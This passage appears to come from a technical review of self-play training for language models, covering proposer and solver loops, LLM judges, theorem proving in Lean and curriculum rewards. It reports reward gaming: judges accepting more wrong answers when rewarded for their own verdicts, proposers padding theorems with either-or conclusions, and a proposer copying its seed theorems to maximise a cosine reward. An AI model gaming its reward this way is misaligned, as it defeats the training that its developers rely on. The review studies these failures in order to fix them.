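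After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy fell slightly to 20%. It gave about as many wrong answers as before, but the share of them it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. This inflation didn't occur when Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the hidden ones, so rewarding the model's own verdicts was the cause. A panel of three judges from different companies' model families also accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

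The pass rate can exceed the true accuracy only if wrong answers pass, so the gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment that limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. But Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When a model could reason, it got about 84% right and the gap was only 0.09. The 0.74 gap therefore applies to a solver that usually fails. A proposer that keeps raising the difficulty would push its solver toward failing that often.

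When Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. Training on these verdicts prevented the inflation but didn't make the solver more accurate.

This judge was allowed to reason and could solve 93% of the problems, while the solver it marked was not allowed to reason and solved about 20%. The judge would not have this advantage in self-play. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows that having a judge solve the task first can make its ratings worse when its solution is wrong. A search procedure repeatedly generated programs and kept those that scored best on a few visible tests and a judge's rating. In two runs on one task, a standard judge gave high scores to wrong programs in 90 and 93 of 96 cases. Making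 the judge solve the task first reduced both counts to zero, because its solution was correct. On another task its solution was wrong, and the number of highly rated wrong programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of those runs, the programs ended up exactly as accurate as the judge's own faulty solution.

A proposer rewarded for intermediate difficulty learns to propose problems that the solver gets right about half the time. If the same model also judges the answers, with no more time or tools than the solver has, its reference answers will be wrong about half the time too. When a reference answer is wrong, the model will reject correct answers and accept any that repeat its mistake.

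## Problems that become convoluted or repetitive

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that finding it taught the solver anything useful. Suppose a proposer uses "or" to join one easy fact to three statements the solver cannot prove, and presents the result as a theorem. The theorem is true because one of its parts is true. A solver that picks a part at random and tries to prove it will succeed a quarter of the time. If the proposer's reward is 1 − s, or zero when all eight rollouts fail, it averages 0.65 for this theorem and 0.50 for the learnable task from the earlier tables.

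Unlike with a coin flip, the solver can get better at this theorem by learning to look for the easy part, but that habit helps only with theorems of the same artificial form. Problems can also become repetitive, because even a perfect verifier would keep accepting the same good problem long after the solver had mastered it.

### Either-or theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw a proposer drift toward theorems of this kind during a long training run in Lean. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs and a set of 3,323 target theorems. Most of the targets came from human mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. The researchers had removed theorems that other provers could prove easily or that seemed false.

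One round goes as follows.

1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer's reward is R_solve × R_guide.

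R_solve is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem's success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. R_guide comes from a third copy of the model, the guide, whose weights stay fixed during self-play. The guide reads the target and the new theorem and gives three scores: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if some premises are unnecessary. The formula is

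R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

but a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The instructions put either-or conclusions with several unrelated parts in that range, so these theorems earn nothing.

The formula penalizes other flaws less. A tidy theorem that has nothing to do with the target can score 4 out of 8, and a tidy copy of the target can score 3. R_solve has to discourage the copies, which it can usually do because the solver has never proved the target and will usually fail all eight attempts at a copy too.

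With this system, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it had about twice as many generations.

Bailey and colleagues then removed the guide, leaving R_solve as the proposer's only reward. After about 4 million generations, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but they were increasingly convoluted. More than 80% had either-or conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times their normal length. The solver had far more usable training problems than in the run with the guide, yet it proved fewer targets. The number of problems in the useful range of difficulty is therefore a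 poor measure of a curriculum's quality.

### How much the guide helped

To estimate where each run was heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the number of generations, R₀ is the share proved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid sets where the curve rises, and B sets how steeply it rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it.

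That gap of 1.6 points could be due to uncertainty in the fits. When the researchers refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap is slightly larger, but it is a difference between two uncertain ceilings. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, equal to the gap. Leaving out the last 30% of the main run's data also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%. Refitting one run doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

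The measured curves are better evidence, since the run with the guide was ahead throughout training. The guide probably helped somewhat, though the evidence that it kept the theorems tidy is much clearer.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target probably mattered more than the guide did. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The complete system's ceiling was 7% above that baseline, and the version with targets but no guide kept most of the gain.

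Before the final run, the researchers also did part of the guide's work themselves. They ran a long trial, looked for flaws in the proposals, and revised the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. The low share of either-or theorems in the final run therefore mainly shows that penalizing them works. A proposer might pad problems in other ways that the instructions hardly penalize. Unnecessary premises, for example, lower the score by only one point out of eight. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that learns during training which proposals lead to solved targets.

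Their records contain a hint of what such a guide could learn from. Across the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the related theorem was usable for training more often as the solver got closer to proving the target. This could be because the theorems were useful stepping stones, or because the solver was getting better at the whole topic.

### A solver that stops varying its answers

Rewards based on success rate work only if the solver sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Reinforcement learning can remove that variation, because the solver's entropy tends to fall as training makes successful outputs more likely.

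Bailey and colleagues tested this by training the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares rollouts within a group. The solver's entropy collapsed, so it wrote almost the same proof each time it tried a theorem. It then either always succeeded on a theorem or always failed, and the success rates clustered at 0 and 1. R_solve is 0 at both values, so the proposer had nothing to learn from. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO with no proposer.

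Changing the shape of the reward wouldn't have helped, because p(1 − p), the straight-line reward and the band also give 0 when p is 0 or 1. More rollouts wouldn't have helped either, because the solver's true success probability, not just the estimate of it, was close to 0 or 1. The cause was the way the solver trained, but a designer who saw only the proposer's rewards might conclude that the proposer was writing trivial and impossible theorems.

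The solver's method in the main run avoids the collapse partly by ignoring theorems that the solver already proves more than half the time. Entropy still declined slowly under this method without a proposer, but stayed stable with one. New problems seem to keep the solver's outputs varied, which gives the proposer a usable reward. Bailey and colleagues think group-based methods could still work if designers added a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

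### More theorems or more kinds of theorem

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, try to define what a proposer of convoluted theorems fails to do. They point out that two earlier systems had the same problem. STP needed filters to remove inelegant theorems, and Minimo's proposer wrote longer conjectures instead of deeper ones.

Their framework treats all theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems can be neighbors only if every prover in some broad class has nearly the same success rate on both. The proposer starts from the theorems in the current training set and moves to neighbors by random steps, and the solver trains on what it finds. Chen and Li assume that the graph is well connected, so that for every finite set A of theorems

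(total number of neighbors, summed over A) ≤ κ · (number of links leading out of A),

for some constant κ. At least a fixed share of the links from any set then lead to theorems outside it. Under this and some assumptions about how well the solver generalizes, they prove that the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The number of theorems could grow exponentially even if every new one were just a longer arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose a second goal, maximizing the number of theorems within τ steps of one that the solver can prove. They illustrate it with two solvers that can each prove six theorems. The first solver's theorems are all in one cluster, while the second's are spread over two, so the second solver has more new theorems within reach.

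To pursue this goal, they measure how widely a set of training theorems would spread if the proposer took τ more random steps from it:

Div = 1 / Σₓ (q(x)² / π(x)).

Here q(x) is the chance of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is a weight that, in the simplest random walk, grows with the number of neighbors x has. If every weight is 1 and the walk is equally likely to end at any of N theorems, Div equals N, so it acts as a count of the theorems the walk can reach. A hundred variants of one either-or theorem would add little to Div, because walks from all of them would end at mostly the same theorems. The improved proposer chooses among each theorem's neighbors to maximize Div.

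The run without a guide shows why the distinction matters, because its solver could prove more and more of the proposed theorems without improving on the targets. The theory is harder to apply. It assumes that the system can list any theorem's neighbors efficiently, but the definition of a neighbor refers to every prover in the class, and nobody could check them all directly. Chen and Li show how a trained network could estimate the similarities used in their measure. If that network estimated a low similarity between a convoluted theorem and the simple one inside it, the proposer would get credit for variety it hadn't produced.

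In self-play on programs, Liu and colleagues tracked rewards alongside epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure a set of problems contains for a learner with limited computing power. Between the first two of nine rounds, the solver's average reward for finding a program's input rose from 0.15 to 0.57, while the epiplexity of those tasks rose by about 1%. They conclude that steadily rising rewards can hide unstable or degenerate problems. The comparison doesn't prove that anything went wrong between those rounds, because a solver that was improving at tasks of constant quality would produce the same numbers. Wei and colleagues provide a more concrete example of artificial problems in code. Their bug-planting model tended to write one-line changes that taught the solver little.

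### Why repetition penalties miss repeats

Most designers know that a proposer may repeat itself, and many reduce its reward when it does. R-Zero groups similar questions in each batch using BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences two texts share. The reward for each question then falls by its group's share of the batch, so it falls by 0.1 if the group makes up 10% of the batch.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why this penalty fails. First, it covers only the current batch, so a proposer could repeat the same few thousand distinct questions every round and receive almost no penalty. Second, it compares wording. Li and colleagues found three slightly different phrasings, from different rounds, of a question that asks how many arrangements of the letters in MATHEMATICS keep the vowels apart. Other questions ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and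 n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and differ only in the numbers.

The R-Zero penalty fell during training while repetition rose. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are probably too high because the instructions told GPT-4o to count two problems as duplicates if they use the same core technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

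*Questioning the Questions* shows how differences in wording can hide repeated question types within a single batch. In a sample of 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round, the three most common types made up 59.5%, and BLEU had split the most common type into 22 groups. Suppose a type fills 44% of a batch. Each of its questions would lose 0.44 from a difficulty reward of at most 1 if BLEU put them all in one group, but only 0.02 if BLEU split them evenly into 22 groups.

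### Comparing what the solver has to do

R-Diverse compares solutions instead of wording. A separate coding model writes a short Python function to solve each question, using plain variable names and taking the question's numbers as inputs. A second model converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the system can measure how similar any two questions are. By this measure, the three MATHEMATICS questions should be nearly identical.

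The system also remembers questions from earlier rounds. A new question's penalty for resembling them is

½ · max(0, closest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average − 0.25),

where "closest" is its similarity to the most similar stored question and "average" is its mean similarity to all of them. A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25. The first term discourages copies, and the second discourages questions from areas that the proposer has already covered heavily. Stored questions make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it keeps practicing older skills while the proposer moves on.

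Over five rounds, R-Diverse raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory, and 50.5 when it compared questions by wording instead of by solution programs, so both parts seem to help. The solver for which the proposer wrote the questions got between 47% and 51% of them right in every round, which suggests that they stayed at a suitable difficulty.

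The share of duplicates under R-Diverse fell from 59% to 53%. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because the judge was shown only the three earlier questions that R-Diverse's own similarity measure ranked closest, and the proposer had been trained to score low on that measure. If the proposer had learned to repeat questions in ways the measure missed, the judge might never have been shown the earlier versions.

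*OCNR*, presented at ICML 2026, instead uses a detector of familiar problems. The detector works on the solver's internal activations, so it measures how familiar a question is to the solver rather than how similar two texts are. Each round, the proposer writes twice as many questions as the solver needs, and the detector learns to distinguish the questions that the solver trained on from those held back. It learns one central point for the familiar questions and measures each question's distance from that point. The proposer earns a bonus for questions that look unfamiliar.

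A single center may be too simple for a solver that has trained on several unrelated kinds of problem. A badly written question could also look unfamiliar and earn the bonus, so the rest of the reward has to exclude nonsense.

R-Quest, the system from *Questioning the Questions*, uses a simpler check. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each proposal with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. If it classifies any of them as the same type of exercise, the proposal gets no difficulty reward. When a fraction q of the batch is of one type, a proposal of that type passes with probability about (1 − q)⁸, which is 43% for q = 10% and 6% for q = 30%. Common types therefore lose nearly all their difficulty reward, and rare types keep most of it.

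The same researchers ran the competing methods under one protocol. The table shows each method's best average mathematics score over five rounds, for each of two starting models.

| Method | What it compares | Qwen3, 4B | OctoThinker, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | Wording, within a batch | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | Solver activations, against past training questions | 49.6 | 28.1 |
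| R-Diverse | Solution programs, within a batch and against past questions | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest without its validity check | Type of exercise, within a batch | 50.3 | – |
| R-Quest | The same, plus a validity check | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero is 0.7 points here, compared with 3.5 in the original R-Diverse experiments. The researchers rebuilt both R-Diverse and OCNR from their published descriptions, so the new versions may be less well tuned than the originals. The table also uses only each method's best round, so it doesn't show any later decline, which R-Diverse and OCNR are mainly meant to prevent. Even so, the table gives little evidence that either method affects peak performance much.

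R-Quest compares problems only within a batch, not with those from earlier rounds, yet it scored half a point higher than R-Diverse even without its validity check. A memory of earlier rounds may therefore matter less than Li and colleagues' own tests suggest, provided that the comparison within a batch covers more than wording. The difference is small enough that it could be chance.

Discouraging repetition too strongly can also do harm. When R-Quest compared each proposal with 16 others instead of eight, the five most common types of problem fell from 30% to 17% of the fourth round's questions, but the solver did worse in every round. The researchers suspect that the stricter check rejected harder versions of familiar exercises along with plain repeats. A type of problem can still be worth practicing after it first appears, but the check doesn't distinguish a harder variant from a copy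 with either number of comparisons.

Repetition also seems to be the less serious of R-Zero's two problems. In ten-round runs, R-Quest's performance fell slightly without its novelty check but stayed above the starting model's, while removing its check for ill-posed questions made performance collapse.

### Removing words at random

The methods above all have to recognize a repeat before they can penalize it. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) avoids that step by banning a new random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary for each batch, except for a few tokens that the question format requires. The ban applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

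Suppose a stock question depends on ten particular tokens. If each token has a 75% chance of being available, all ten are available in 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of batches. The proposer can often find substitutes, but it can't settle on a fixed set, because those may be missing next time. Forbidding a token sets its probability to zero for that batch, so the proposer can't learn to offset the ban as it could a penalty that only lowers the probability.

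Dineen and colleagues tested this in a version of R-Zero that marks the solver's answers against the proposer's. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Solver and proposer | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No tokens removed | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Removing a quarter of the vocabulary helped the larger model by 4.4 points and hurt the smaller one by 1.8. Dineen and colleagues think a larger model has more ways to express an idea when some words are missing. A designer would have to find the right amount of vocabulary to remove for each model. The smaller model's one-point gain is not strong evidence of a benefit.

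The runs without dropout drifted toward easy questions. In a single round, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. The incentive can't explain this drift, because the proposer gets no reward for questions with agreement above 0.7, and most of its questions therefore received none. One such question was how many batches of cookies it takes to make 60 when each batch fills five trays of 12. Like Allen and Stäblein's Countdown proposer, this one may have got stuck where nearly all its proposals scored zero. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions were in the rewarded range, compared with 17.6% when a quarter of the vocabulary was missing.

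Measures of shared wording barely changed during this drift, but the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, stopped growing after the second round. With dropout, the score ended about 15 higher, and the larger proposer used 2,868 different tokens instead of 1,881, even though fewer were available to it at any one time.

The extra variety came with more wrong answers. An outside model judged 38% of the larger proposer's stated answers correct in the last round without dropout, and 32% with it. To test whether the gain from dropout came from the questions or from something else in the loop, Dineen and colleagues took the larger models' last-round questions, with and without dropout, and kept only those whose answers an outside model confirmed. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the dropout questions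 scored 41.3 and the other scored 38.2, so the questions themselves were better. Part of the advantage may be quantity, since a separate count found 325 correct questions in the rewarded range with dropout and 163 without.

Variety in the questions may not explain the whole gain from dropout. Two methods that only limit how fast the proposer's entropy falls raised the larger model's score to 41.6 and 41.5, gains about half as large as dropout's. Yet they barely changed features of the questions such as length and the amount of numerical detail.

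Dropout also did harm when the proposer and solver differed in size, lowering the average score by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter proposer and a 4-billion-parameter solver. Raising the randomness of the proposer's sampling, the simplest way to get more varied text, failed completely because the proposer could no longer produce enough properly formatted questions to fill a batch.

### Starting from documents or real problems

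Another approach gives the proposer something from outside the loop to write about. Bailey and colleagues' targets are one example, and removing them hurt performance more than removing the guide did. *GASP* (2026), short for guided asymmetric self-play, brings real data into self-play for coding models. In *SPICE*, the proposer sees a document from a large collection, and the solver doesn't. Its designers also wanted the documents to keep the model from inventing facts and then training on them. *SPICE* reports larger gains in mathematics and general reasoning than earlier self-play methods without documents.

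Putting a new document or target in each prompt makes it harder for a proposer to repeat itself, because the subject changes each time. The proposer can still generate the same type of question about every subject. A proposer given a real problem may also copy it, which is why Bailey and colleagues' guide gives copies the lowest relevance score.

Basing problems on real material doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from becoming convoluted. Bailey and colleagues classify both GASP and SPICE as systems that reward the proposer only for the solver's success rate. Their own run without a guide used the same kind of reward and had a real target behind every proposal, but it still filled up with either-or theorems after about 4 million generations. A shorter run would have shown little sign of the problem. A document-based proposer might create false difficulty in a different way, such as by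 asking for an obscure figure that the solver could only guess.

The methods in this section depend on outside help to different degrees.

| Method | What it adds from outside the loop |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout | Nothing |
| OCNR | Nothing |
| R-Diverse | Two existing models, one to write solution programs and one to compare them |
| Self-guidance | 3,323 target theorems, hand-written scoring instructions and 2,048 examples of well-formatted scores from GPT-4.1 mini |
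| GASP | Real data for coding |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents |

All of these systems start from a language model already trained on human text, so none is fully independent of human data. The methods in the first three rows can generate as many questions as the computing budget allows, but nothing in them favors questions that anyone needs answered. Targets direct the proposer toward such questions, but someone has to collect them, and a proposer that writes only for unsolved targets has fewer to work from as the solver proves more of them. Documents are much easier to collect than good problems and cover a wide range of subjects, but a proposer that uses them depends on what people have written, including their mistakes.

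## Rewarding proposals for what the solver learns

A problem can be valid, new and moderately difficult and still teach the solver nothing useful. The most direct remedy is to train the solver on the problem, measure how much it improves, and reward the proposer for the improvement. In principle, the proposer then gets no reward for any of the useless example tasks. The solver already gets the trivial task right, so it can't improve. It never finds a correct answer to the impossible task, so it has nothing to reinforce. It will still be right half the time on the coin flip, however long it practices. The proposer gets a reward for the learnable task, but only until the solver has mastered it.

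In practice, a designer has to decide what the solver should get better at, and then detect an improvement that may be very small.

### PowerPlay

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes an early version that admits a task only if the solver improves, rather than rewarding the improvement. PowerPlay searches for a new task paired with a change to the solver, and accepts the first pair that passes three tests.

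1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

The first test excludes trivial tasks and the second excludes impossible ones. Each task also needs a deterministic procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded, so the result cannot be random. At the start, even copying an input to the output can count as a new task. Once the solver can copy, that task fails the first test, as does any other task it can now do.

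The third test can take the most time. The simplest approach repeats every earlier task after each change, which takes longer as the collection grows. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses, so the system retests only the tasks a change could affect. Since PowerPlay accepts whichever pair it can find and check fastest, it then favors changes that affect few earlier tasks.

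That preference could let in useless tasks. One example is the program that prints whether the hash of a particular string is odd or even. If the old solver gets it wrong, PowerPlay can store the right answer in an unused part of the solver, and the pair passes all three tests even though the solver is no better at the next string. Schmidhuber discusses the general risk that the system could invent trivial tasks forever by giving each one its own part of the solver. He answers that storage eventually runs out, which forces the solver to reuse code, and that tasks it can solve with existing code are often easier to find. He adds that experiments are needed to study these effects.

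### Measuring learning progress

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) traces the idea of rewarding improvement to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. It also links the idea to Oudeyer and Kaplan's research on intrinsic motivation, which studies learners that explore without an outside reward. The term "learning progress" comes from a 2007 paper by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses learning progress to choose among a fixed set of tasks. The system favors tasks that have recently produced fast progress, but keeps trying the others because the best task changes as the network learns. The paper compares measures of progress based on how much the network's complexity grows during training with measures based on how much its loss falls. The loss is high when the network assigns the right answer a low probability.

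- Prediction gain is the fall in loss on the example that the network has just trained on.
- Self-prediction gain is the fall in loss on a fresh example from the same task.
- Target prediction gain is the fall in loss on an example from the final task that the designer cares about.

Prediction gain takes the least compute of the three, but it is biased. Graves and colleagues show that, for small training steps, its expected value equals the true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradient.

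Suppose a network predicting the coin flip has a single weight, the log-odds of heads, and currently gives heads and tails equal probability. After one training step of size α on a flip, its loss on that flip falls by about α/4, whichever side came up. A task whose answer is always heads gives the same prediction gain, so the measure can't distinguish the two tasks. If the gain is measured on a fresh example instead, the always-heads task still gives α/4, while the coin flip gives zero on average.

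The bias did less harm in the experiments than this suggests. On 20 question-answering tasks, prediction gain clearly beat choosing tasks at random, by a wider margin than self-prediction gain did. But a related measure, the squared length of the gradient, did much worse than random choice on 169 copying tasks. Graves and colleagues also found random choice surprisingly hard to beat.

Target prediction gain is closest to what a designer wants, but it tends to be very noisy. The network may also be unable to improve on the final task early in training. In the copying experiment, a network trained only on the hardest version learned nothing.

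Noise is also a problem when the solver's result is either right or wrong. Suppose a designer measures the success rate on the coin flip with eight rollouts before training and eight after. The difference averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.25. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01, small enough to detect an improvement of a few percentage points, would take 5,000 rollouts each time. Over many proposals the apparent gains and losses cancel, so the noise doesn't favor coin flips. But if the designer replaced negative differences with zero, a coin flip would earn about 0.10 on average with eight rollouts.

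### SOAR's trial training runs

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure the solver's improvement by training copies of it. Their system, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one as proposer and one as solver. It measures progress on a reference set of outside problems. The researchers took competition problems that the model had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts, used half for the reference set and kept the other half for the final test.

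1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, in four groups of 64. It never sees the reference problems.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each group for ten steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 problems from the reference set. The group's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the solver's accuracy before this training.
4. Every question in the group receives that reward, and the proposer updates.
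5. The system discards the copies unless the average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01. In that case, a copy trained on the best group becomes the new solver.

If X is a group of questions, Q the reference problems, θ the solver's weights and θ′ the weights after training on X, the reward for each copy is

R(X) = Acc(θ′, Q) − Acc(θ, Q).

The last step of the round keeps the proposer from earning the same reward forever. In one run, the reward rose until the solver was replaced at about round 27. It then fell because the new solver had less to gain from the same kind of question. The reward rose again before a second replacement at about round 86.

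To test the trained proposers, the researchers had each one write 128 questions, then trained new solvers on these questions and the reference problems. The table shows the share of test problems that the solvers solved at least once in 32 attempts. The success-rate proposer was trained with the Absolute Zero reward.

| Training questions | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
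| Plus 128 from a success-rate proposer | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Plus 128 from a SOAR proposer | 19.1% | 11.2% | 9.0% or 11.1% |
| Plus 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

The two SOAR figures for OlympiadBench come from proposers trained with MATH and HARP as their references, so some of the benefit carried over to a set of problems that no proposer had used as its reference. The solvers still rarely succeeded on a single attempt, with accuracy on MATH rising from 0.5% to 1.6%.

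SOAR's advantage over the success-rate reward is largest on MATH, where the results also varied most. One of the three success-rate proposers wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three sets. The success-rate proposers' questions were also less varied, with a Vendi score of 10.8, compared with 32.0 and 34.7 for SOAR's. But the comparison put the success-rate reward at a disadvantage, because the researchers averaged it over each group of 64 questions to match SOAR's procedure, even though it can score every question separately.

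Many of the useful questions had wrong answers. SOAR doesn't verify the proposer's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 36.5% of the SOAR proposers' answers correct, compared with 55.5% for the success-rate proposers. For the questions that led to a new solver, it judged 32.8% of the answers correct. One question in a successful run was to find the value of x in "the equation" f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which has no definite solution, and the proposer gave the answer as 2. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a solver that has stopped improving, the structure and variety of questions matter more than correct answers. The results show that a set with many wrong answers can help, but not that the wrong answers were harmless. Nobody corrected them and trained again, and repairing R-Zero's invalid questions did improve its solver.

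Measuring progress this way takes a lot of computation. Each round requires 16 short training runs, so 200 rounds require 3,200. A full run with a fairly small model used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

All that work also gives the proposer little information. Each round produces at most four different rewards for 256 questions, and a trivial question in a good group earns the same reward as each of the other 63. Groups with more useless questions should score lower over many rounds, but the effect of any one question is much smaller than the noise, since one extra correct answer on the 64 reference problems changes a copy's score by 1.6 percentage points.

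### CompassPlay's estimate from one step

*CompassPlay* avoids these training runs by estimating how much one training step on a task would help. Let L_ref(θ) be the solver's loss on correct solutions to the reference problems, and let g be the gradient of its loss on a correct solution to the proposed task. A training step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg, so the improvement is

U = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg).

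For a small step, the change in the reference loss is approximately its gradient, g_ref, multiplied by the change in the weights:

L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

U ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adds up the results. The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case training on the task also helps with the reference problems. The system needs only the two gradients, and it can score each task separately.

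The inner product also depends on the lengths of the gradients:

⟨g, g_ref⟩ = ‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between them. Suppose the reference gradient has length 1. A task with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5, while one with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of only 0.1 scores 1. A proposer could therefore earn more by writing tasks with larger gradients, even if they were less relevant to the reference problems. CompassPlay uses the cosine alone as its reward, so the first task earns 0.5 and the second 0.1.

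The cosine ignores the gradient's size. As the solver masters a task, the gradient shrinks, but its direction can stay the same, so a nearly trivial task could keep a high cosine although the solver has little left to learn from it. CompassPlay limits this problem by giving the reward only to tasks on which the solver's attempts have mixed results.

The coin flip would pass that filter, but it should earn less than it does under a success-rate reward. The correct answer is sometimes heads and sometimes tails, and for a solver that guesses evenly, the gradients for the two answers point in opposite directions, so the cosine should average about zero, apart from any effect of the answer format. This follows from the formula, but the coding experiments don't test it because they use the Absolute Zero checks for repeatable output.

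### Results in coding

The CompassPlay experiments used the Absolute Zero training loop with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, although the training tasks were all about programs. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Proposer's reward | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
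|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

CompassPlay gained 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, and its average was higher on all eight benchmarks. The coding result is more reliable because the runs varied much less. The mathematics gain is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of CompassPlay's runs. In mathematics, reference solutions also influenced CompassPlay's reward, which gave it information that the other method lacked.

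Part of the gain comes from extra computation. Calculating the gradients raised the average computing time for a 200-step run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. At 40 GPU-hours, it was behind in both.

The evidence for using the cosine rather than the inner product comes from one run of each. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine did better by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics, but the inner product led in mathematics until about step 160. Both runs used a gradient based on the solver's reinforcement-learning objective, which matches how the solver actually trains. The main experiment instead used a gradient that estimates the effect of imitating a correct solution. The reinforcement-learning gradient did worse for the same computing time, and a full run with it took 161 GPU-hours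 instead of 93.

The researchers also built their own version of SOAR, since no public code was available. They ran it once, for 20 rounds, which took 109 GPU-hours, and it ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model in both subjects. The compute comparison is informative, but the accuracy comparison is weak because the run had a tenth as many rounds as the original and the researchers had to change the procedure in five ways to fit it into their training system.

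### When the proposer sees the reference problem

CompassPlay's reward failed when the researchers applied it to theorem proving in Lean. They used the 3,323 target theorems from Bailey and colleagues, but showed the proposer targets that the solver had already proved instead of unsolved ones. For each new theorem, the proposer saw one of these solved targets, called the seed, and the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of that seed. The proposer could therefore read the problem that its reward was based on.

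The proposer learned to copy its seed theorems. A theorem that differs from its seed only in the names of its variables has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction and the cosine is close to its maximum of 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposals eligible for a reward were near-copies of their seeds. A proposal counted as a near-copy if its token overlap with the seed, meaning the number of distinct tokens the two share divided by the number that appear in either, was above 0.8. By a separate measure, 77.5% of the eligible proposals at iteration 39 were identical to their seeds after names and spacing were standardized. Under a reward for difficulty alone, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

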